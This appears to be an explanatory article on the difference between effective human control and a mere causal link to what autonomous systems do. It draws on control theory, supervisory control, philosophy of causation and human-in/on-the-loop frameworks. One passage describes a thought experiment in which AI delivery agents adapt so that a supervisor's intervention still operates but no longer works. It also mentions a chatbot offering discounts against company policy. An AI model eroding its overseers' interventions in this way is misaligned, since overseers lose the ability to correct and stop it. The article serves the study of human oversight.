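# Effective human control and causal control: when a person can change what a system does

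## What is the difference between causing and controlling what a machine does?

Effective human control is a person's ability to change, stop or redirect what a machine does while the outcome is still open. A causal link requires only that something the person did, or failed to do, contributed to the outcome. With simple tools, a person usually has both. Someone who swings a hammer causes the blow and can also stop it short. With machines that run by themselves, a person can have a causal link without control, because these machines keep going after the people who built and started them have turned to other things. The distinction matters to engineers, philosophers of responsibility and lawyers who write rules for weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), but these groups use different words for it.

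Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second. A pedestrian is standing nine metres ahead with their back turned, and the robot's software has classed them as a shadow. On its default course (what it does if nobody outside it intervenes), the robot will hit the pedestrian in six seconds. A programmer wrote the software, and a dispatcher sent the robot out. Two supervisors in different offices, Ines and Tom, are watching the robot on their screens, and each has a stop button. Tom's button works, but a technician disconnected Ines's last week and forgot to tell her. A stop command takes half a second to reach the robot, which then needs another second and 0.75 metres to brake, so Tom has just under five seconds to press his button.

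The programmer is one of the causes of the impending collision, since the robot would have braked with better software. She can still change how the robot behaves by sending out a corrected version, but that takes an hour. The dispatcher is also a cause, since there would be no collision without the trip. He can send a recall command, but the robot carries it out only at the next street corner, forty metres on. The pedestrian gets hit whether or not Ines presses, so she neither causes the collision nor can prevent it. Tom can stop the robot by pressing in time, and if he does nothing, his omission becomes one of the causes of the collision.

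These verdicts about causes come from the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test. We suppose that the person had not acted, keep everything else the same, and consider whether the outcome would have differed. If it would have, the act has a causal link to the outcome. For an omission, we suppose instead that the person had performed the missing act. Many people's acts pass this test, including those of the customer who ordered lunch and the pedestrian, who might have stood somewhere else. The test also has a well-known flaw. If two dispatchers had each sent the order, and either order was enough, removing just one would change nothing, so neither dispatcher would count as a cause. Philosophers have proposed various repairs, and for a case like this one it is enough to remove both orders together.

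Effective control depends on the options a person still has, not on who wrote or sent what. A person has effective control over a system if, for each hazard that matters, some action open to that person would bring the system to an acceptable outcome, in time and with a stated reliability. Any action by the programmer would come too late. The dispatcher can change the robot's route, but that does nothing about this hazard. Ines can do nothing unless she can reach Tom by phone within a few seconds. Tom's control also gives him a causal link to the outcome, whichever way he decides, but the programmer's and the dispatcher's causal links don't give them control.

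### Options that only look like options

Ines's button is what Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call a "pseudo-option", a means by which someone only seems able to influence a system. They hold that a person who oversees an AI system needs "causal power", the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, in particular to the risk. A mere observer lacks this power, as does a person with a broken stop button or a person whose actions are ignored by default. The last case can occur even when the hardware works. For example, a reviewer whose objections nobody reads is in the same position as Ines.

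A person can also lose control of a system while its controls still operate. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a group of AI agents that runs a delivery service. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles and repair agents keep the communications working. At first every trip needs a fresh route, so a human supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Over time, checkers learn to keep verified routes for reuse, and repair agents get better at restoring failed relays. The next time the supervisor tries to close a region, vehicles enter it anyway, because a checker has sent a stored route through a repaired relay to a dispatcher. Deliveries have become faster and no agent has exceeded its permissions. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer closes the region. Han and Boyle call such an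 intervention "operable but ineffective". The case is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is plausible for any system that finds new ways to do its job.

Their paper also puts the idea into symbols, and a slightly simplified notation is enough to follow it. Let $h$ stand for the history of the system, including its present state, and let $A(h)$ be the set of interventions that an authorised supervisor has available at that point, within a limited budget for responding. The interventions that work then form the set

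$$W(h) = \{ a \in A(h) : R(a,h) \le \epsilon \ \text{and} \ S(a,h) \ge u \}.$$

The risk $R(a,h)$ is the probability that a specified bad effect still happens within a fixed period after intervention $a$, in the worst case among the adaptations and disturbances the analyst declared in advance. The service $S(a,h)$ is how much useful work the system still does. The supervisor needs at least one intervention that keeps the risk at or below the ceiling $\epsilon$ and the service at or above the floor $u$. When the agents learn to get around the withheld routes, withholding those routes stays in $A(h)$ but drops out of $W(h)$. If $W(h)$ is then empty, the supervisor has lost control over the bad effect.

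Only some cases need a service floor, meaning a minimum level of service. Shutting down every vehicle would meet any limit on risk but fail any service floor above zero. That matters if the vehicles carry blood to hospitals, but a floor isn't needed when only one lunch is at stake. The definition of effective control refers to an "acceptable outcome", which can include a service floor or leave it out.

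A non-empty $W(h)$ is also not enough, as Han and Boyle point out, because the supervisor must still pick the right intervention and carry it out with the time and resources available. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, similarly requires that the operator have a way to modify or deactivate the system, or to keep it from engaging a particular target, and enough time to take in the information and decide. An action is therefore "open" to Tom only if he can take it from his desk with what his screen shows him, so a working button is of little use if the picture has frozen.

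The definition also needs to exclude outcomes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the robot had recognised the pedestrian and was already braking. Every action open to Ines, including drinking her coffee, would then be followed by an acceptable outcome, and she would seem to have control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, rule out such cases by requiring that the goal not be "a foregone conclusion". Their example is the sunrise, which humanity can count on without controlling it. Effective control should likewise require that the person's action make the difference between the default course and the acceptable one.

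### Degrees of control, and what it is relative to

Tom's control is a matter of degree. Suppose the radio link loses one stop command in fifty, and Tom notices the danger and presses in time in nine cases out of ten. If the two kinds of failure are independent, he prevents 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%, of such collisions. That is more than enough if the aim was to halve the number of accidents, but far too low if the aim was to let through no more than one in a thousand. This is why the words "with a stated reliability" are needed. Han and Boyle note that someone must be responsible for choosing the number, since it determines whose risk and whose service are counted.

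Car makers have used degrees of this kind for years. CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), a glossary entry for automated driving, follows the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 and defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside support. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that the standard has four levels, C0 to C3, and that the assessment assumes drivers of average ability, which is less strict than Han and Boyle's worst case. Controllability is also broader than effective control because it includes the reactions of bystanders. A pedestrian who jumps clear of the robot avoids the harm, but the jump gives nobody control over the robot because it doesn't change what the robot does.

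Whether someone has control also depends on who they are, which system and hazard are involved, and when. Chin and colleagues stress the first two. They say that control is never all or nothing, and that any claim about it should name who is in control and at what level. A delivery company that has lost control of one robot may still control its delivery business. The hazard matters because an action that reduces one danger can increase another. If the pavement robot is on a tram crossing, Tom's button still protects the pedestrian ahead, but pressing it halts the robot on the rails, which creates a new danger. To have control, a person needs an action that works against each hazard, though it need not be the same action every time.

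The time at which we assess control matters most in arguments about designers. An hour earlier, the dispatcher had excellent control over this collision, since he could have left the robot in the depot. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper from 2021, gives the older example of an archer, who has meaningful control of the shot through their skill in setting it up, sensing the changing wind and firing during a lull. The archer can do nothing more once the arrow is in the air, but it would be odd to say that they never controlled the shot.

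Design can give a programmer a good deal of control over how often a hazard arises, but it doesn't put anyone in a position to stop the robot now. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two dimensions of control in American rules on autonomous weapons, one that people build in by design and one that lies in a human's ability to terminate an engagement. A year ago, the programmer could make collisions of this general sort rarer. But she knew nothing of this street or this pedestrian, whereas the archer at least saw the target, and the robot has been sensing and deciding ever since she finished. The 2021 paper goes on to describe a hypothetical arrow that steers itself back onto the course a human programmed. According to the paper, no human controls this arrow, although it acts in keeping with human intent. That seems the right description of a well-designed robot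 on an ordinary day.

### Competing uses of "causal control"

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Beside "effective control", the phrase "causal control" suggests the bare causal link that the dispatcher has, but some authors use it to mean nearly the opposite. "On controllability in agentic AI", a 2026 survey by Nguyen and three co-authors in *Minds and Machines*, separates causal control from normative control, according to Cao (2026) in *What Makes Creation Human?*. Causal control here is the technical ability to intervene in the system. Normative control requires that the intervention be informed, justified and carried out by a competent authority. So Tom has causal control and the dispatcher, for this collision, does not. A hacker who breaks into the stop channel has causal control without normative control. This sense of causal control is close to effective control, though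 a little weaker if someone can have it without being able to intervene successfully.

Philosophers of free will use "causal control" in another sense. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, names it as one of three conditions for free will, along with intentional agency and alternative possibilities. An agent has causal control in this sense when its own intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, are the difference-making causes of its actions, whatever those actions achieve. Ines, who decides to press her button and does so, has causal control over her pressing even though the robot keeps moving. A sleepwalker who falls against Tom's button stops the robot without having causal control. List asks whether AI systems could meet the three conditions, so the robot itself might have causal control in this sense. Because the term has these other uses, "causal link" is the safer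 term for merely contributing to an outcome.

"Control" by itself also has varied meanings, and Chin and colleagues collect definitions from several fields. Military writers tend to mean a commander's authority over subordinates, which Ines may well formally have over the robot. Some psychologists separate objective control from subjective control, and Ines has plenty of subjective control until she hears about the technician. Control engineers mean making an output behave as desired by manipulating an input, and their mathematical notion of controllability is stricter and stranger than the everyday one. Chin and colleagues settle on the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they want to apply to governments and schoolteachers as well as to power plants. This broad definition suits their subject, which is how people and societies lose control over what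 they care about. It is too broad for judging whether someone can stop a robot, because a person can reach their goals without any influence over the machine.

### Why the difference matters

For safety, a person counts as a safeguard only if they have effective control. An assessment that counts both supervisors because each has a stop button is wrong, since only one button works. The error would go unnoticed while the robot runs normally, because the buttons look alike until somebody presses one. Han and Boyle separate effective control from justified control for a related reason. An intervention is effective if it works given what has actually happened to the system. It is justified only if it would work under every history that the records leave open. If the technician kept no notes of which buttons he disconnected, Tom's button is effective, but nobody is yet entitled to rely on it.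 A test would help if it checked that the button stops the robot, rather than just that it lights up.

Blame follows causation more closely, but not completely. Most accounts of moral responsibility, as Sterz and colleagues summarise them, require a causal connection to the event, sufficient knowledge and some degree of autonomy. The programmer may deserve blame for careless work even though she can do nothing in the last six seconds. Ines deserves no blame for the collision, even though she was on duty and will look bad in the incident report. Tom, unlike the others, may have to answer for failing to act, because he has a working button.

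The same confusion can weaken rules that require human control. If a regulation demands only that a human take part, a company can comply by hiring Ines. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2018 paper, warns that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee them a meaningful role, for instance when they must decide based on automated information they cannot check. It proposes estimating how much causal responsibility the human really has for the outcome, on the premise that meaningful human control requires at least some. Legislators may not be satisfied even if the human's buttons work. A United States delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, described an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the weapon system recommends. This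 operator helps cause every strike and could refuse any of them, but in the delegation's view exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

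## How does control engineering define control?

Control engineers define control by its result. A 1990 textbook by Doyle and co-authors, which Chin and colleagues quote, gives the aim of a control system as making some output "behave in a desired way by manipulating some input". The input is something the controller can set, such as throttle position, and the output is the quantity someone cares about, such as speed. Control requires both manipulating the input and getting the desired output. A driver who works the throttle of a car with a seized engine manipulates an input to no effect, like Ines with her dead button. A passenger in a car that happens to keep to the speed limit gets the desired output without manipulating any input.

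### The feedback loop

Most control systems work by feedback: they measure the output and use the measurement to correct the input. The University of Waterloo's *What is Control Theory?* uses the example of cruise control. The car is the controlled process, which engineers call the plant, and the speedometer is the sensor. The cruise-control device is the controller, which compares the measured speed with the speed the driver has set. If the car is too slow, the controller opens the throttle, which is the actuator, and the car speeds up. The speedometer then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats.

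Suppose the driver sets the speed to 100 km/h, and holding that speed on a flat road takes 20 units of force. A simple controller supplies those 20 units, plus 2 more for every km/h by which the car falls short. On a hill that requires 30 units, the car slows until it settles at 95 km/h, where the shortfall of 5 km/h brings the force to 20 + 2 × 5 = 30. A better controller also adds up the shortfall over time and keeps raising the force as long as any shortfall remains, so the car returns to 100. Neither controller needs to measure the hill. Engineers call control without a feedback loop open-loop control. A toaster on a timer works this way, heating for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. The archer's shot is also open-loop, since all the correcting happens before the release.

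In the cruise-control example, the device controls the speed from moment to moment, while the driver chooses the goal and can take over with the brake. Engineers can therefore call a process well controlled when no human is controlling it, or even when no human could stop it. With AI in the control loop, humans may no longer control the goal either. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) describes agents that can change the controller, its tools and its objectives during operation.

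Engineers also mean more by control than limiting what a system does. Joslyn, in *Semantic Control Systems* (1995), gives the example of a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. If every constraint were a form of control, the valley would control the ball, and whatever keeps any stable object stable would control that object. Joslyn objects that the word would then no longer distinguish controlled things from uncontrolled ones. In control theory, a controlled quantity has to stay stable despite changes that would normally move it, as if the ball stayed in place while the valley changed shape around it.

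### Influence without control

A person can influence every part of a system and still be unable to bring it to where it should be. The usual demonstration starts from a linear model in discrete time steps:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t).$$

The state $x(t)$ is a list of $n$ numbers that describes the system at step $t$, and $u(t)$ is the input. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $B$ describes how the input changes it. The system is controllable, in the mathematical sense, if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other.

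Start at zero and apply one input. The state moves by a multiple of $B$. One step later the system's own dynamics have turned that push into a multiple of $AB$, and a second input can add a new multiple of $B$. Continuing in this way, the inputs can reach any combination of the columns of $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on. Żak (2010), in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems*, a set of lecture notes, shows that no new directions appear after $n$ steps. So the inputs can reach every state exactly when

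$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,B,\; AB,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,] = n,$$

which means that these columns point in $n$ independent directions. Starting from somewhere other than zero makes no difference, because the inputs then only have to make up the gap between where the system would drift and where it should go.

A freezer has two compartments and a single dial. The state is how many degrees each compartment is above its target. Both compartments hold their temperature when nobody touches the dial, so $A$ is the identity matrix, and the dial moves both by the same amount, so $B = (1,1)$. The freezer starts at (5, 2). Cooling by two degrees brings it to (3, 0). Cooling by five brings it to (0, −3), with the second compartment three degrees too cold. No sequence of inputs brings it to (0, 0), because the dial cannot change the three-degree difference between the compartments. The rank test gives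 the same result, because $AB$ equals $B$, so the matrix has two identical columns and its rank is 1 instead of 2.

The operator is a cause of both temperatures, and either one would have been different if they had turned the dial differently. They can bring either compartment to its target but not both at once, which is what matters if the food in both has to stay safe.

A second dial would solve the problem, but sometimes a single dial is enough. Suppose the second compartment has a small regulator that removes half of any deviation at each step. Then $AB = (1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, which points in a different direction from $B$, so the rank is 2. The operator can apply an input of −9 and then one of +4, which takes the freezer from (5, 2) to (−4, −8) and then to (0, 0). On the way, the second compartment drops to eight degrees below target, which may ruin its contents. Mathematical controllability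 concerns only where inputs can take a system, not what happens along the way, how long it takes or how strong the inputs must be.

Textbooks also disagree about what "controllable" means. Żak calls a system "reachable" if inputs can take it from zero to any state, and "controllable" if they can bring it from any state back to zero. The two properties coincide when $A$ is invertible, but can differ when it isn't. In one of Żak's examples, the state goes to zero within two steps if nobody does anything, and the system counts as controllable because the zero input "brings" it there. This outcome, like the sunrise, happens whatever anyone does, which is a good reason to prefer reachability, the stronger property.

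Żak shows that one can always separate a system that fails the rank test into a part that the inputs can steer and a part that they cannot affect. In the original freezer, the second part is the temperature difference between the compartments. If heat leaks through the wall between them, that difference might shrink from 3 degrees to 1.5 and then to 0.75, and the operator need only bring the average to its target and wait. Engineers call a system stabilizable when the part that the inputs cannot affect shrinks toward zero by itself, as it does here. If the difference grew instead, the operator could not stop it with the dial.

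Effective control does not require mathematical controllability, which is the ability to take a system from any state to any other. Tom's button can't make the robot speed up or turn left, but it can take the robot from moving to stopped, which is all the pedestrian needs. Controllability is also not sufficient for effective control, because it sets no deadline for reaching the new state.

Operators also need to know what state the system is in. A system is observable if someone who knows the inputs and watches the outputs for a limited time can work out its initial state. When the measurements are $y = Cx$, the test resembles the earlier one: the matrix formed by stacking $C$, $CA$, and so on up to $CA^{n-1}$ on top of each other must have rank $n$. Suppose the freezer's display shows only the average of the two deviations, 3.5 degrees. That reading fits (5, 2), (7, 0) and (2, 5). In the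 original freezer, it changes only if someone turns the dial, which shifts all three candidates equally, so the operator can't tell them apart. In the freezer with the small regulator, the next reading is 3, and only a start at (5, 2) fits both readings. A system can be observable but not controllable, like the robot that Ines can see clearly but has no working input to, or controllable but not observable, like a car with working controls and a painted-over windscreen.

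### Events that nobody can prevent

Other systems change through separate events, such as an order arriving, a machine breaking down or a missile leaving its tube. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham survey the control theory they founded for such systems. In this theory, a supervisor observes each event and then determines which events may come next. It can disable controllable events, such as the start of a job, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or a lost message. It also can't make an event happen. Reniers and Cai explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) that the supervisor in the original theory only enables and disables events, and the plant determines which enabled event occurs.

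Let $L$ be the set of all event sequences that the system could produce without supervision, and let $K$ be the smaller set that someone is willing to allow. Write $\overline{K}$ for the sequences in $K$ together with all their beginnings, and $\Sigma_u$ for the events that the supervisor cannot disable. Ramadge and Wonham call $K$ controllable if

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

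The condition is that if an allowed beginning is followed by any event that could happen next and that the supervisor cannot disable, the longer sequence must also be allowed. Otherwise, the system can reach a point where one more event would break the rule and the supervisor cannot prevent it. Ramadge and Wonham prove that, for a non-empty $K$ that contains all its own beginnings, a supervisor can hold the system to exactly $K$ if and only if this condition is met.

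A weapon example shows how demanding the condition is. A missile operator can permit a launch or withhold it. A civilian may walk into the target area before or after the launch, and once launched, the missile hits. Nobody can disable the civilian's arrival or the hit. The rule is that the missile must never hit after a civilian has arrived. If the civilian arrives first, the operator can keep the rule by withholding the launch. But if the operator launches and then the civilian arrives, nothing forbidden has happened yet, so $K$ includes this sequence. The next event may be the hit, which breaks the rule and which nobody can disable, so $K$ is not controllable.

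Also forbidding the sequence "launch, civilian arrives" doesn't repair the rule, because the operator can't disable the arrival and so can prevent the sequence only by never launching. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every $K$ has a single largest controllable part, so there is always a least restrictive way to keep to a rule, although that part may be empty. It isn't empty in their example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The least restrictive way to keep the animals apart, while ensuring that both can always return to their starting rooms, is to shut one animal in its starting room whenever the other goes out.

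Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, gives a case closer to the delivery robot. A warehouse robot must stay out of the area where people work. It can enter that area from two groups of shelves, but only one of the routes has a traffic light. Once the robot is among the shelves on the route without a light, no controller can keep it out, so the controller must stop it at an earlier light, before it reaches those shelves. That light is the last point where waiting can keep the robot away from people, though a bystander might see no reason for the wait.

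The basic version of the theory does not include timing or probabilities, which limits what we can learn from it about human control. It treats a civilian who turns up once in a million launches the same as one who turns up every time, so it rules out a launch into an empty desert as well as one into a market square. The definition of effective control with a stated reliability is less strict, and a launch into the desert might satisfy it.

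The other limitation is that the supervisor can't force an event, as Tom does when he presses stop. Suppose the missile could turn away into an empty field. In the original theory, the operator can permit the turn but can't ensure that it happens before the hit. Reniers and Cai add "forcible" events, which the supervisor can trigger and which can pre-empt events it can't disable. If the turn is forcible, the operator can launch, watch the target area and turn the missile away when a civilian appears, provided there is enough flight time left. Adding this one command that works after launch is enough for the weapon to pass the test for the rule about civilians.

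The operator also has to see the civilian. If people can enter the target area unseen at night, an empty area and an occupied one look the same on the operator's screen, although the operator should permit the launch in the first case and withhold it in the second. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives a general result for the original theory, which is that a supervisor that sees only some events can hold a system to $K$ exactly when $K$ is both controllable and observable. Roughly, $K$ is observable if two histories that look the same to the supervisor never call for opposite decisions about the same event.

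Ramadge and Wonham's theory fits better than the rank test for judging whether a person can prevent harm, because their condition is about keeping a system within limits even when some events can't be prevented. That is closer to the job of someone who oversees a machine than being able to move the system to any state, which is what the rank test checks. But the theory is hard to apply to large systems, because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of parts. Ten robots with three states each have 59,049 joint states.

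### How many responses does a controller need?

The missile operator's trouble is that one crucial response is missing. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), turned this kind of shortage into a general law in the 1950s. By variety he meant the number of distinguishable possibilities, and his law of requisite variety gives the least variety of outcomes that a controller can achieve. It has an assumption that people often leave out: for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Under that assumption,

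$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

With eight disturbances and two responses, at least four outcomes remain. Suppose the wind leaves a wheel pointing in one of eight compass directions, and an attendant can either leave it alone or give it half a turn. The attendant can make sure that the wheel ends up pointing north, north-east, east or south-east. No policy can narrow the outcomes further, because it must use the same response for at least four of the wind's eight directions, and the same response to four different directions gives four different outcomes. To bring the wheel to north every time, the attendant would need eight different responses.

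One person with a stop button may be able to control a robot that can go wrong in a thousand ways. Pressing the button stops the robot whether it is heading for a pedestrian, a dog or a shop window, which breaks the assumption that the same response to different problems leads to different outcomes. This is what makes stop buttons so useful. But the variety comes back if we describe the outcomes more finely. A supervisor who cares whether the robot stops on a pavement or on a tram crossing needs more than one response.

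Chin and colleagues use requisite variety more loosely, to mean that a system has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of its goals. That capacity includes physical power, how often the system can act, and whether its decision-making uses the power it has. One of their examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges have the same powers as before but now face more disturbances than they have responses for, so the court can lose control without any AI system gaining it. The example makes sense, but nobody could put numbers into Ashby's inequality for a court, so his law serves here more as a useful comparison than as a proof.

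### Holding a variable still

Philosophers often explain causation through interventions. On James Woodward's influential account, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. In many formal models, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that feedback control of a variable, such as an engine's speed, differs from setting it in this way, and that fixing the variable can destroy the feedback control.

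Weinberger's main case is the Watt governor, a device that regulated steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. If a mill owner connects another loom, the engine slows a little, more steam comes in, and the engine settles at a slightly lower speed with enough steam for the extra work. On Weinberger's account, the governor matches the supply of steam to the load. Weinberger points out that it can't keep the speed constant, as textbooks commonly say it does, because without a change of speed the arms wouldn't move and the steam supply wouldn't change. The simple cruise control that settled at 95 has the same shortcoming. Controllers that return to the set speed came only in the 1920s.

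Suppose someone clamps the engine's speed, for instance with a strong external motor. This keeps the speed perfectly constant but stops the control mechanism from working. The arms never move, and the steam no longer follows the load. Weinberger concludes that this kind of control requires people *not* to intervene on certain variables. They can still change the load or the length of the arms without breaking the loop.

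In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, widening the drain makes more water flow out, but only for a while. The water level falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain until the outflow again matches the inflow from the tap. Only turning the tap changes the outflow permanently. The person who widens the drain therefore causes the extra outflow at first but does not control the outflow in the long run. Similarly, a person who changes the quantity that a self-correcting system corrects has only a temporary effect on it.

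It is unclear how much this changes. Weinberger grants that it is consistent with Woodward's account, which already allows that causal relations hold only under some interventions. What counts as spoiling the mechanism also depends on what someone is trying to do. An engineer who wants a steady supply of steam should leave the speed alone. But if a worker's sleeve is caught in a loom, the engine should stop, and someone who shuts off the steam by hand is right to break the loop. In safety work, an intervention is any human act that makes the system depart from its default course, such as changing a set speed or cutting the power.

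### Do engineering definitions fit people and institutions?

All these definitions start from a plant with inputs and outputs. Chin and colleagues object that governments and teachers can be in control without the physical interventions that such definitions require. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, go further and argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never command it. They recommend replacing control with "attunement", which means watching how the system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control. That seems right. If a teacher seats two noisy friends at opposite ends of the room and the lesson is quieter as a result, the teacher has shaped the conditions and seems to have had some control over the noise.

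The engineering concepts also apply more widely than the objection suggests. LibreTexts, an online textbook library, notes that people apply controllers in macroeconomics and other non-physical systems. A central bank that raises interest rates when inflation is above its target is running a feedback loop. Unlike a freezer, however, people anticipate what the controller will do. Firms that expect a rate rise may change their plans before it comes, so the matrices $A$ and $B$, if anyone could write them down, would change with the policy.

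Chin and colleagues, who define control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them, count as a goal any state of the world that someone desires, or any set of such states. They separate the "entity" that sets the goal, which may be a person, a company or a whole research community, from the "system" that the entity uses to achieve it. To be in control, an entity needs four things:

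- It can set goals, and can change them when circumstances change.
- Its system has a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The system has enough variety to handle disturbances.
- The goals of the system's parts fit the overall goal and one another well enough.

Control can fail at any of these. The second and third come from engineering and cybernetics, so the proposal builds on the older definitions more than it replaces them. The fourth matters when the parts have aims of their own. One of Chin and colleagues' examples is an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy.

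The biggest advantage of the new definition is that it makes goal-setting part of control. In the cruise-control loop, the set speed comes from outside the loop and the driver doesn't appear in the equations, so an engineer can call the loop excellent even if the driver has no say in the speed. Under the new definition, a driver who can't change the set speed has lost some control, however well the car holds it. The definition also covers losses of control in which every machine follows its instructions, such as the court's trouble with fake evidence. Under it, people can also stay in control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

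This breadth makes the definition less precise. The rank test gives the same answer whoever applies it, but Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to those who set the goal. A person can therefore gain control easily by wanting less. Suppose Ines, having learned about her button, decides that her only goal is to write accurate collision reports. She can do this reliably, and it takes some effort, so she seems to be in control again. Chin and colleagues can reply that, on their account, replacing a productive goal with an unproductive one is itself a way to lose control. But then someone has to judge which goals are productive, and the definition doesn't specify who.

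It also gives people credit for success that depends on others. A customer who orders lunch every day, and always gets it, has set an attainable goal and reliably achieved it. Chin and colleagues rule out success by pure chance, but this customer succeeds by relying on the programmer, the dispatcher and Tom. An engineer would say the customer's only input to the robot is the order form. If the company changed its routes, the lunches might stop and the customer could do nothing about it.

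The engineering approach is the better starting point for asking whether a person can change what a machine does, because it requires us to name the input, the output and the events that nobody can prevent. Chin and colleagues' definition is more useful for asking whether the people affected had any say in the goal. The two can lead to different conclusions about the same street. If a city council imposes a speed limit on delivery robots to reduce collisions, and collisions fall over the next year, the council has set a goal and achieved it, even though none of the councillors could have stopped the robot that was six seconds away from the pedestrian.

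## Which positions in the chain of causes let a person change the outcome?

The councillors who set a speed limit, the dispatcher who sends a robot out and Tom with his stop button are all in the chain of causes behind what the robot does. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers usually describe such positions in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" takes part in each decision, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. People use these terms loosely, as Baum and Laux (2026) complain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. For example, computer scientists use "human in the loop" for an annotator who must label examples on request before a learning system can continue. They also use it for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, even though the hiring system runs without the manager's input.

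Baum and Laux replace the metaphor with a causal test of whether the system still produces an output when the person contributes nothing. If it doesn't, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it does, but the person could have stepped in and changed the result, the person is on the loop and works like a switch.

### Gates and switches

In their definition, a human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can produce an effective output without that human's contribution. A loan officer who must sign every approval is in the loop even if the software has already written the letter, because the letter has no effect until the officer signs it.

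A human is on the loop if every default run produces an output without them, but in some possible run they intervene and prevent, modify or override the output or the process. They can intervene on the software, the output before it takes effect, a person who works inside the process, that person's tools, or the surrounding organisation. For example, a manager acts as a switch when they take a careless loan officer off the job.

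The dispatcher is a gate for the trip because the robot stays in the depot until he sends it. Tom is a switch. Ines seems to be neither, because her button doesn't work, although a strict reader could object that in some possible run she reaches Tom by phone in time. The definition is easy to meet because it requires only one such run.

Two imaginary weapons in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* show how little it takes to be in a position to change an outcome. Both weapons choose their specific targets themselves. Nobody can override Weapon A once it has chosen, while the operator of Weapon B can veto the attack but has very little time to do so. If she succeeds once in a hundred attempts, she is still in a position to change the outcome, but she does not have effective control over the weapon. Baum and Laux treat the right causal position as typically necessary for oversight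 but never sufficient, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

### The break between approving and vetoing

Engineers have long described the division of work between people and machines as a matter of degree. The best-known scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind between these two levels, from gate to switch, and that the scale does not mark the change.

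Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a road. At level 5 it waits at the kerb until Tom approves. At level 6 it announces that it will cross in five seconds unless he objects. While Tom is at his desk and paying attention, the two settings give nearly the same results, so a demonstration might not reveal any difference. If he has stepped away, the robot stays at the kerb at level 5 but crosses at level 6. The settings also differ when the radio link loses a message, as it does one time in fifty, because a lost approval causes a delay and a lost veto may cause a collision.

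So a gate is safer if producing no output is safe, but often it isn't. If a rocket is heading for a town and the defence system waits for an approval that never comes, the rocket lands. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a five-level scale for weapons that also separates gates from switches. At the third level a human must approve each target, and at the fourth the weapon attacks by itself under a supervisor who can abort. They rank the fourth level as less human control than the third and would allow it only for purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome. That ranking seems right for a conscientious operator, but Baum and Laux point out that a well-prepared person with a switch may provide better oversight than one who approves everything at a gate.

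The break matters in practice because many organisations expect to cross it. Nearly all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, who works with the energy industry, wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. At some point in that process, the output will go through if the person does nothing, where previously it would have been blocked.

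### When a switch can act

Baum and Laux distinguish switches by when they act. Tom intervenes during operation, which they call synchronous. An analyst who reads last week's collision logs and has the robots slowed down near schools intervenes after review, which they call asynchronous. She changes later trips but not the ones in the logs. A fleet manager who bars the robots from tram crossings each morning, and revises the list as reports come in, intervenes in advance by setting limits, which they call anticipatory.

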